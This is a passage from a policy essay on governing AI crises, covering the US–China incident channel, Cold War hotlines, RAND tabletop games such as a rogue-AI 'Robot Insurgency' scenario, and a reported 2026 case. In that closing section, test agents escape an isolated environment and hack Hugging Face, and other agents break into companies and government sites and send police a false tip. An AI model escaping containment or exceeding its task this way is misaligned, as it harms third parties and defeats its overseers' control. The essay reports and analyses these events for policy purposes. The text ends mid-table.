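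Iraq is an uncomfortable precedent because the officials who had an interpretation ready led their country into a war on poor evidence. AI companies and armed forces will also have interpretations ready, and more money to promote them. Agreeing on criteria in advance could help more than having a persuasive story. If governments had already declared that a leak of a model's weights requires escalation, a developer would find it harder to dismiss one as a minor security problem. A criterion for patterns of incidents could also make officials consider a series of small warnings together, even if each would seem familiar on its own.

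This reply answers only part of the objection. Preparation can affect how governments interpret a warning, and better monitoring might reveal one sooner, but neither helps if no warning comes. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot show that none will come, since their argument depends on how suddenly AI systems become able to defeat human control, which nobody knows. But the possibility is a good reason to write agreements that governments could adopt even without a crisis, as they did in Kigali, and to begin with the least burdensome parts.

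### How countries without frontier developers could take part

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed the first HFC amendment, although they had little influence over the world's chemical industry. A country without frontier AI developers could similarly draft a module that the major powers have neglected. It might cover early warning for countries that depend on foreign AI services, technical help after an attack, or a duty on providers to keep hospitals running if they withdraw a model. Poorer countries would need to circulate such a text before a crisis, since they had little say in the banking rules after 2008 partly because others had already set the agenda.

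Wilkinson and colleagues argue that crisis negotiations depend on "middle powers" such as Canada, India, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. These countries can host talks on neutral ground, cast decisive votes or control supplies that others need. Before Kigali, informal discussions alongside the official ones let governments explore ideas without committing themselves. A middle power could host similar talks on AI, perhaps alongside the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

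Control over supplies probably gives a country the strongest claim to a seat. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that produce most advanced AI chips, so any agreement that tracks chips needs Dutch cooperation. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the Executive Council. A country that hosts large data centres could pass a law letting its authorities disconnect a customer. It could then offer to use that power on behalf of other members in return for a part in the drafting.

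Countries outside the two leading AI powers have helped to write one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI, and finds that eight of the twenty jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed it. But the convention covers AI systems in general and creates no duties specifically for the most capable models. Hoxtell (2025) writes in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the convention's influence will depend partly on whether countries outside Europe ratify it.

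Many poorer countries lack the staff to draft anything. Even South Africa, a G20 member, had no rules on general-purpose AI that met the mapping study's criteria, and it withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that international institutions include crisis preparation in their technical assistance, and suggest regional crisis hubs and shared facilities to monitor and investigate incidents. Countries in a region could also share a small group of lawyers and engineers and negotiate as a bloc, as the African Group has done in talks on sharing pathogens.

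The rules on who governs an agreement after its adoption deserve particular attention. The main MIRI draft gives control to the United States and China, which may later admit others to the Executive Council. In the version on the book's website, Article III creates a conference of all members that sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects the council. A small country that accepted the main draft in an emergency would have no vote on later changes to the limits, whereas under the website version it would help elect the council that proposes them.

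## The US–China channel for AI incidents

MIRI's suggested first steps include secure communication between senior officials, and after two summits the United States and China have at least agreed to set this up. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that the governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke at the time of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The two countries agreed to the channel for incidents in September, when President Xi visited Washington.

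### Two accounts of the September agreement

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange in the dialogue is due by November. China's version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same commitments but calls the subject artificial intelligence.

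The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. For now the difference is mostly stylistic, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. It could matter later if American officials read "SI incidents" as covering only the most capable models, while Chinese officials expect a warning about any serious AI failure.

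China's Commerce Ministry was more specific about who is in charge. It placed the dialogue under the existing trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and said the two had already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The governments also described different aims. Bessent said future talks could cover protocols for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control and with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. A Chinese spokesman called the dialogue a pathway to "global AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

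Putting the channel under the trade talks helps because Bessent and He speak often and can reach their presidents. But neither man's staff investigates cyberattacks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in earlier government talks on AI, and that China's internet regulator played a supporting role. A dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the channel. The current tariff truce lasts only until January 2027, according to World Journal's *川普下周訪中促AI對話 貝森特讚美中破冰 預告年底第4度川習會*.

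### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings of serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) describes the channel as something Bessent hoped to build with China, so it was evidently not working yet. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

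Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account of the meeting did not mention military limits either, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

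The Korea Times had suggested that the leaders' meeting might be the exchange promised for November. If so, the meeting produced no published terms for the channel. However, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is not yet clear whether the two teams met that day or what they agreed.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

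The best-known crisis channel also began with a two-page agreement between rivals. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a way to end the crisis. Both governments resorted to broadcasting messages by radio because it was quicker. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct link, which opened at the end of August.

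The link was a pair of teleprinter lines, not a red telephone. The designers preferred text because a leader who has to reply immediately in conversation may misunderstand or say something rash. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. An undersea cable and land lines through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki carried the messages, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators tested the line every hour with harmless passages of prose. Each government promised to deliver any message promptly to its head of government.

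The first serious test of the hotline was the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. The Soviet fleet nearby could have taken this for the start of an American intervention, so President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the aircraft were flying. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria, and Johnson ordered American warships closer to the Syrian coast. The hotline could prevent a misunderstanding, but it did not remove the two governments' conflict of interests over the war.

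### What a channel for AI would need

A channel for AI incidents would need several things that its founders have not yet announced:

- Each side needs named people on duty at all hours, with deputies. A minister's office is no substitute, because the minister may be asleep or on a plane.
- The messages need an agreed format, so that an officer at three in the morning can fill in the known facts and mark the rest as unknown. Washington and Moscow have used standard forms since 1988, when they opened centres to exchange notifications about missiles.
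- The two sides need the same definition of an incident. Otherwise one will read silence as concealment when the other simply saw nothing to report.
- Both ends need engineers who can understand a list of network addresses or a description of how an agent behaves, and who can act on it.
- The people on duty need permission to answer. They should at least be able to confirm receipt and ask technical questions without waiting for their political leaders.

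The channel would also be no faster than the incident reports it relies on. California allows 15 days to report most incidents, so the American officer on duty might have nothing to send for two weeks after one occurs.

### Calls that nobody answered

The weakest point in crisis communication between Washington and Beijing has been whether officials are allowed to answer. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally, but he could not reach any of them by phone for hours.

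The countries later set up a telephone link between their defence ministries, but it did not solve the problem. On 4 February 2023, immediately after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart. China refused, later saying that the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The equipment worked, but China treated the call as a favour it could withhold from a country that had offended it. It had similarly cancelled several military talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

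Chinese officers rarely have authority to discuss a crisis before the leadership has decided its position. Some Chinese officials also oppose having a dependable hotline, arguing that it would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

American officials can also face accusations of disloyalty for using such contacts. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and told him that none was coming. Trump later suggested that Milley's contacts with China amounted to treason, which may discourage other officials from making similar calls.

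An AI warning could fare better than the calls Washington made in 2001 and 2023, when it mainly wanted to explain itself or get its crew back. Beijing would have a reason to read a message about where an intruder is, even during a quarrel, because the information would help it. The reverse case is harder, because Chinese officials would have to admit that a Chinese model had got into American systems.

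### An invented example: the first message

Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents on what it believes is an isolated network. A fault gives the agents access to the internet, and they break into the computers of a Chinese port operator. The company notices after six hours, disconnects the agents it can find and calls the FBI. The US government now knows that American software is inside Chinese critical infrastructure and that no US official ordered the intrusion.

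| Part of the message | What Washington would write | What Washington would fear | What Beijing would suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Agents from a company's test entered the port's network at a stated time, without government orders | Admitting fault before it knows the facts | A cover story for an intelligence operation |
| Technical details | Network addresses, stolen accounts and the software flaw the agents used | Exposing a flaw that American spies also use | An incomplete list that leaves another way in |
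| Current state | The company has disconnected 40 agents and does not know whether others remain | Having to correct itself within hours | That the remaining agents are there on purpose |
| Request | Block the addresses, keep the logs and confirm receipt | That Beijing will publish the message | A trick to make the port shut itself down |
| Next contact | An engineer's number and an update in two hours | Questions about the company's secrets | An attempt to learn how the port's network works |

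In a message to Beijing about an AI incident, Washington's statement that it did not order the incident would be the most important part and the least believable, since Washington would say the same if it were lying. Facts that Beijing can check would help more. For example, if the message gives the exact minute the company will close certain accounts, Chinese engineers can watch whether the traffic stops. Details that embarrass the sender, such as the company's name and the mistake it made, would also make the message somewhat more believable.

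Speed matters for the same reason. Under China's one-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure, Beijing may well hear from the port first, and an American message that arrives the next day will look like an excuse. The first message should therefore go out even if it is incomplete. The 1986 nuclear convention likewise lets a state send the details later. Sending an incomplete warning is easier if both sides have already agreed that an early warning is not an admission of fault.

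### Contacts between scientists

Officials could borrow some of their definitions from scientists, who have been meeting for longer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and bring together senior researchers, mainly from China and the West. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China.

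In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on a list of red lines, which included AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. Their statement from Venice that September, which is more relevant to a crisis channel, called for agreements through which national safety authorities would register models, report incidents, set tripwires and prepare contingency plans together. In Shanghai in July 2025 they asked governments to demand evidence of safety from developers before deployment.

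These statements are not binding, and most of the signatories already worried about the risks before they met, so their agreement shows little about what their governments would accept. The statements are useful because Chinese and American experts have worked through the same terms and know whom to call. Some also have access to leaders. Xi, for example, wrote to Yao in 2024 to praise his work.

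Such meetings have affected policy before, although the effect is hard to measure. Soviet and American scientists met from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the Americans argued there that defences against missiles would provoke the other side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument in 1967, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Many historians give the scientists some credit, but the cost of the defences and doubts that they would work also pushed both governments towards the treaty.

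### From a channel to lasting rules

Channels for managing incidents have sometimes led to lasting rules, mostly about warnings and conduct. In 1971, eight years after their hotline opened, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained event that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and to use the hotline for urgent messages. Notification had previously been optional.

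The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, signed after years of collisions and near misses, prohibited mock attacks on each other's ships and required ships to keep a safe distance. Naval officers met almost every year to discuss complaints, usually without publicity. The agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, probably because the incidents were hurting both navies and neither had to give up any ships. But the rules and the regular contact began together, so the agreement is weak evidence that regular contact leads to rules.

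The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. The two countries began regular talks on safety at sea in 1998 and agreed on voluntary rules for encounters between ships in 2014, adding rules for aircraft a year later. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. A hotline for cybercrime followed a 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

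A duty to warn is the most likely rule to come out of the AI channel, because it would add little to what both governments have already announced. Rules on what companies may build or release would be much harder to agree on. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the dialogue should next consider what developers must do before they release a system. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, has also said that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

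## RAND's crisis simulations and what such exercises can show

Governments can practise for an AI crisis by simulating one. Most AI crisis simulations so far have been tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through their decisions without using real computer systems. The largest series is probably the *"Day After" AGI Games* run by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation that says it has held hundreds of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but usually means a hypothetical AI system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

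### How a tabletop exercise runs

The organisers write a scenario and give each participant a role, such as defence minister or head of a power company. A facilitator describes the first events and tells the group what to decide. After some discussion, the facilitator brings in new information, which may show that the group's first assumption was wrong, and the group decides again. Everyone then reviews what they did, and the organisers write an after-action report. Borchers (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, points out that this kind of exercise takes much less equipment and effort than a technical exercise on a simulated network and also suits people in less technical jobs.

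RAND used its "Day After" method long before the AI games, including in the exercises behind *Strategic Information Warfare*. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the current version. A game lasts two hours, and the players need no preparation. Ten to sixteen people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security adviser.

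The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future and has two turns. In each turn an expert briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn. Afterwards the players reconsider their first recommendations, and some groups also discuss what actions could have prevented the crisis. Notetakers record which questions were central to the discussion, which capabilities the players wished they had, and which "playbooks", or prepared plans, they wanted.

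### The Societal Warfare games

RAND ran its Societal Warfare scenario seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the scenario, Americans are losing jobs to AI and worrying about its safety. China runs an information campaign that exploits these grievances and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

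According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players doubted the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses could keep up. It was hard to tell protest from foreign propaganda, or hacking from sabotage, so they struggled to work out who was responsible and could not settle on a response quickly enough. They also realised that state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the AI systems involved. The players considered help from allies essential, but found no good way to identify the attacker jointly.

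RAND recommends that the US government decide in advance who leads when a campaign crosses state lines, and that it learn to identify attackers and share the findings faster. It also wants partnerships with AI developers before a crisis, and ways to retaliate that do not simply mirror the attack. Its recommendations on public trust include retraining workers and getting credible safety commitments from AI companies.

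The advice on leadership and information follows fairly directly from the games, since players who lacked them lost time. The advice on trust has less support. Players concluded that the Chinese messages worked because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. But the scenario specified that the campaign would cause unrest, and all the players sat on the president's committee, so nobody played the public. Seven such discussions can show what officials and researchers believe about public opinion, but not whether retraining would change it.

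### The Robot Insurgency games

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a cyberattack by an unknown attacker on robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems, which kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

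Players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the incident. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to deter Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. A government can hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so players looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

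All four groups wanted to disconnect dangerous machines, but they stalled because they did not know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could get them switched off. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's broad critical infrastructure sectors as a list of what to protect. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy suspect robots themselves, while others feared that this would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. All the groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, more than a year before the United States and China agreed to set up their channel for AI incidents.

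Although the two scenarios have little in common, players in both asked for faster identification of the attacker, written plans, and better contact with companies and other governments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports requests for better monitoring and early warning of biological threats. RAND designed the games to answer the same questions each time, which makes the overlap between the requests less significant. Notetakers record the capabilities players ask for and those the discussion only implies, so almost any game will end with a list of things for the government to build. The format is much better at collecting requests than at finding reasons to refuse them. Players can still object, and two Robot Insurgency groups raised concerns about civil rights when they discussed shutdown switches.

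### Exercises with serving officials

Some AI companies rehearse disasters in private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. But governments have taken part in several exercises with published results. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three, held with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the British AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

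In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an invented model whose developer the government had publicly backed and funded. In the first turn, officials could put pressure on the developer. In the second, a rival model appeared that was just as capable but had few safeguards. It was also open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem.

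The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis. They could not judge the model's risks independently and had to trust its developer. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had been wrong to back it. Exercises are good at exposing this last kind of problem, because officials are unlikely to write a plan that assumes their own government has made an embarrassing mistake.

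In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, hosted a full day of AI scenarios with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on the discussions, which included people from government, universities and business.

The US government held its first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gathered more than 50 experts at a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They practised sharing information during a cyberattack on an AI system. Participants said responding to such an attack would need a different playbook from the one for an ordinary hack, Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join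 feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reported. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a voluntary playbook in January 2025, so the exercises at least contributed to a document that officials and companies can use.

The international network of AI security institutes also holds "joint testing exercises", but these test AI models. The third examined whether AI agents leak sensitive information, assist fraud or create cybersecurity risks, according to the European Commission. Its results could help officials judge a model in a crisis, but participants did not practise making crisis decisions.

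### Intelligence Rising

RAND's players all advise the same government, whereas in Intelligence Rising, a role-play about AI development, teams representing governments and companies compete. They spend resources, negotiate and make secret moves, and a game master works out the results. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed it to let decision-makers test their assumptions, and it now has five versions, including a board game, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*.

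*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. They found that races between the teams were destabilising, that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that the interests of companies were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes RAND's own game about relations between states during the development of AGI.

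The teams in Intelligence Rising react to each other, so one team's move can change the rest of the game. RAND writes both turns of a "Day After" game in advance, so the players' first recommendation cannot prevent the second disaster, and the game cannot show whether a recommendation would have worked. Intelligence Rising can show what follows from a decision, but only under its own rules. If the designers make careful development slow, careful teams will fall behind, and the facilitators will observe that competition discourages care. The lessons also come from the people who ran the game, and independent observers might have noticed different things.

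### Do exercises improve later performance?

The best evidence concerns the debrief after an exercise. In 2013 the psychologists Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples and found that people who held a structured debrief performed about 25 per cent better on average than those who did not. But many of the people studied soon went on to do similar work, whereas ministers may wait years for an AI crisis, and it will probably differ from the one they practised.

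Research on health emergency exercises is less conclusive. Participants generally say they know the plans better and feel more confident, but few studies follow them into a real emergency. Comparing organisations fairly is also difficult, because those that hold exercises may be better prepared in other ways.

Even a realistic exercise may achieve little. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana simulated a fictional storm, Hurricane Pam, that flooded New Orleans and left many people stranded. Hurricane Katrina did the same thirteen months later, and the response was still disastrous, partly because officials had not finished the plans they began during the exercise. Britain likewise did not finish acting on most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus.

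RAND's after-action reports record what players wanted, but not whether they acted differently once back at work. A follow-up after six months could check, for example, whether each official now has a contact at the main AI companies. Tabletop exercises also let players assume that their orders succeed. If a player orders a data centre to disconnect a customer, the facilitator can say that it has happened. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, therefore proposes operational exercises as well as tabletop ones, on emergencies such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training. In an operational exercise, engineers would have to find the stolen model or restore a safe version themselves.

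### Why a game's outcome is not a forecast

RAND researcher Girven describes the aim of the games as "not prediction but preparedness", but their results are easy to mistake for predictions. In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, China builds an AI system that repairs the flaws American spies use to enter Chinese networks, and a wave of cyberattacks hits the United States. Many players wanted to sabotage the system before they lost their chance, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. A real president might be more cautious than the players, who did not risk a war or have to deal with a team playing China.

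Results also depend on who plays. In Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have it already. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that the players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. In the Robot Insurgency games, 33 of the 50 places went to analysts from RAND and other organisations. One session had only current or former officials, while another had eleven analysts and one official. RAND combined the results of all four sessions, although it had also made small changes to the scenario between them.

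RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* each cover 26 games. They probably count some of the same games, because both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society and their dates overlap. Some of these games may also be among the 17 in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. The number of games is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since a request that appears in all three reports may come from a single game.

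Role-play can sometimes predict decisions well. In experiments published in 2002 and 2005, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green had people act out disguised versions of real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employer. The role-players reached the same decision as the real parties about 60 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as game theorists who only read the descriptions. But unlike an AI crisis, these conflicts had a few known parties and a short list of possible outcomes. Green's participants also played opposing sides, while RAND's players are all on the same side.

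Games could provide better evidence if organisers ran them as experiments, assigning players to groups at random and changing one feature of the scenario at a time. CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, notes that few wargames so far meet these scientific standards, and the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends that governments support more experimental games. As a step in this direction, Smith and colleagues suggest letting future Robot Insurgency players identify the attacker quickly to see whether this helps. If those groups still could not agree on a response, slow attribution would be a smaller part of the problem than earlier players believed.

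### Rehearsing the rules that follow

In these exercises, players mostly practise crisis response, deciding what to shut down, whom to blame and what to tell the public. The European officials came closer to post-crisis rules when they discussed using the attention and money that a crisis brings for lasting preparation. The recommendations from RAND's economic games include emergency spending powers that would take effect when job losses passed a threshold. Agreeing on the wording of such powers with people who oppose them is harder than recommending them.

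An exercise in writing post-crisis rules could use the invented bank failure from the first section, in which a faulty update blocks payments in thirty countries. The players would represent two large AI powers, a small country that buys its AI services abroad, a financial regulator, the developer, a consumer group and a legislature. Each would have private instructions that limit what they may accept, such as how much money their ministry can spend. The group would meet three times over several weeks, because a single afternoon is too short to show how players' interest in a crisis fades.

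| Time in the story | New information | Decisions due |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Payments have stopped, and the developer offers to investigate itself | Who investigates? Which records must the developer keep? When do the emergency orders expire? |
| First week | Payments have resumed, and the developer and one large power have each circulated a draft agreement | Which text will negotiators start from? Who hosts the talks, and who gets a vote? Which rules cannot wait? |
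| Third month | Investigators reject the first explanation of the failure, news coverage has faded, and one large power has a new government | What must developers do, and what triggers the duty? Who decides whether the trigger has been met? Who pays? When does the agreement end unless members renew it? |

At the end, the players either adopt a text or fail to agree on one. The organisers could run the exercise many times and give half the groups, chosen at random, a neutral draft written before the crisis. Judges who did not know which groups had received the draft would then assess how clear the triggers were, how much say the small country had, and whether the rules expired. Unlike the Chernobyl case, this would allow a comparison between groups with and without a draft. If groups without one wrote equally good agreements just as quickly, the argument for ready-made agreements would be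 weaker.

A new group of lawyers would then try to help the developer escape its duties without breaking the agreement's wording, for instance by arguing that a failure was not serious enough to report. The original players would have one more hour to close the loopholes and would need every signatory's consent.

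## The 2026 Hugging Face attack and the proposals that followed it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. By December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, but California had enacted two laws on independent checks of AI systems, and six companies had signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. Work on most of these measures had begun before the attack.

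The attack was an AI incident rather than an AI crisis, because Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped it without political leaders having to step in. It was also a plausible warning shot, because the agents had gone well beyond the task OpenAI gave them and the damage was small enough to leave time for a considered response.

### Disclosure and outside review

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible and that it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In later updates to that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved. It also named its outside advisers: the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike and two independent research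 groups, METR and Redwood Research, which were to assess how the models had behaved.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI disclosed these failures in its own report, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) explains.

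More incidents followed. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. In September OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. In October Anthropic said that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. By autumn, politicians were reacting to a series of incidents, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the Hugging Face attack.

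### Inquiries and a pause in training

By the end of August more than 50 public interest groups had urged Congress to investigate the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents on recent security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), links the increased pressure from federal agencies to the recent breaches, especially the one at Hugging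 Face. But according to Axios, the FTC had begun its investigation before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack.

OpenAI's first precautions were fairly modest. In July it tightened controls on its research computers and accepted that this would slow its research. It went much further in September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and promised to give outside evaluators access inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

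On 25 September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models, and three days later it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) gives these dates and describes the disclosures about government websites shortly before the pause. Those disclosures are a more likely immediate cause of the pause than the attack ten weeks earlier.

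### State laws that were already on their way

Illinois gives a reason for caution about claims of the attack's influence, because it enacted an AI safety law before the attack was public. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July, ten days before anyone outside the companies knew of a break-in. Anthropic had been the first major AI developer to endorse it. Had Pritzker signed the same text three weeks later, it would have looked like a response to the Hugging Face attack.

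California's two bills were already well over a year old when Governor Gavin Newsom signed them on 9 September, though the signing date makes them look more like responses to the attack. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

State senator Jerry McNerney's first version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have given immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by certified AI models. Private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would have certified the models, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains. By January 2026 McNerney had rewritten the bill around a state commission and "independent verification organizations". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit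 group, as the source of the proposal. Experts advising Newsom had also recommended independent evaluation of AI. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes the scheme voluntary, according to Sen. McNerney's office.

The main idea of SB 813 was thus in place six months before the attack. LegiScan's *CA SB813* lists the votes on the bill, which give some evidence of whether the attack improved its chances of passing.

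| Date in 2026 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
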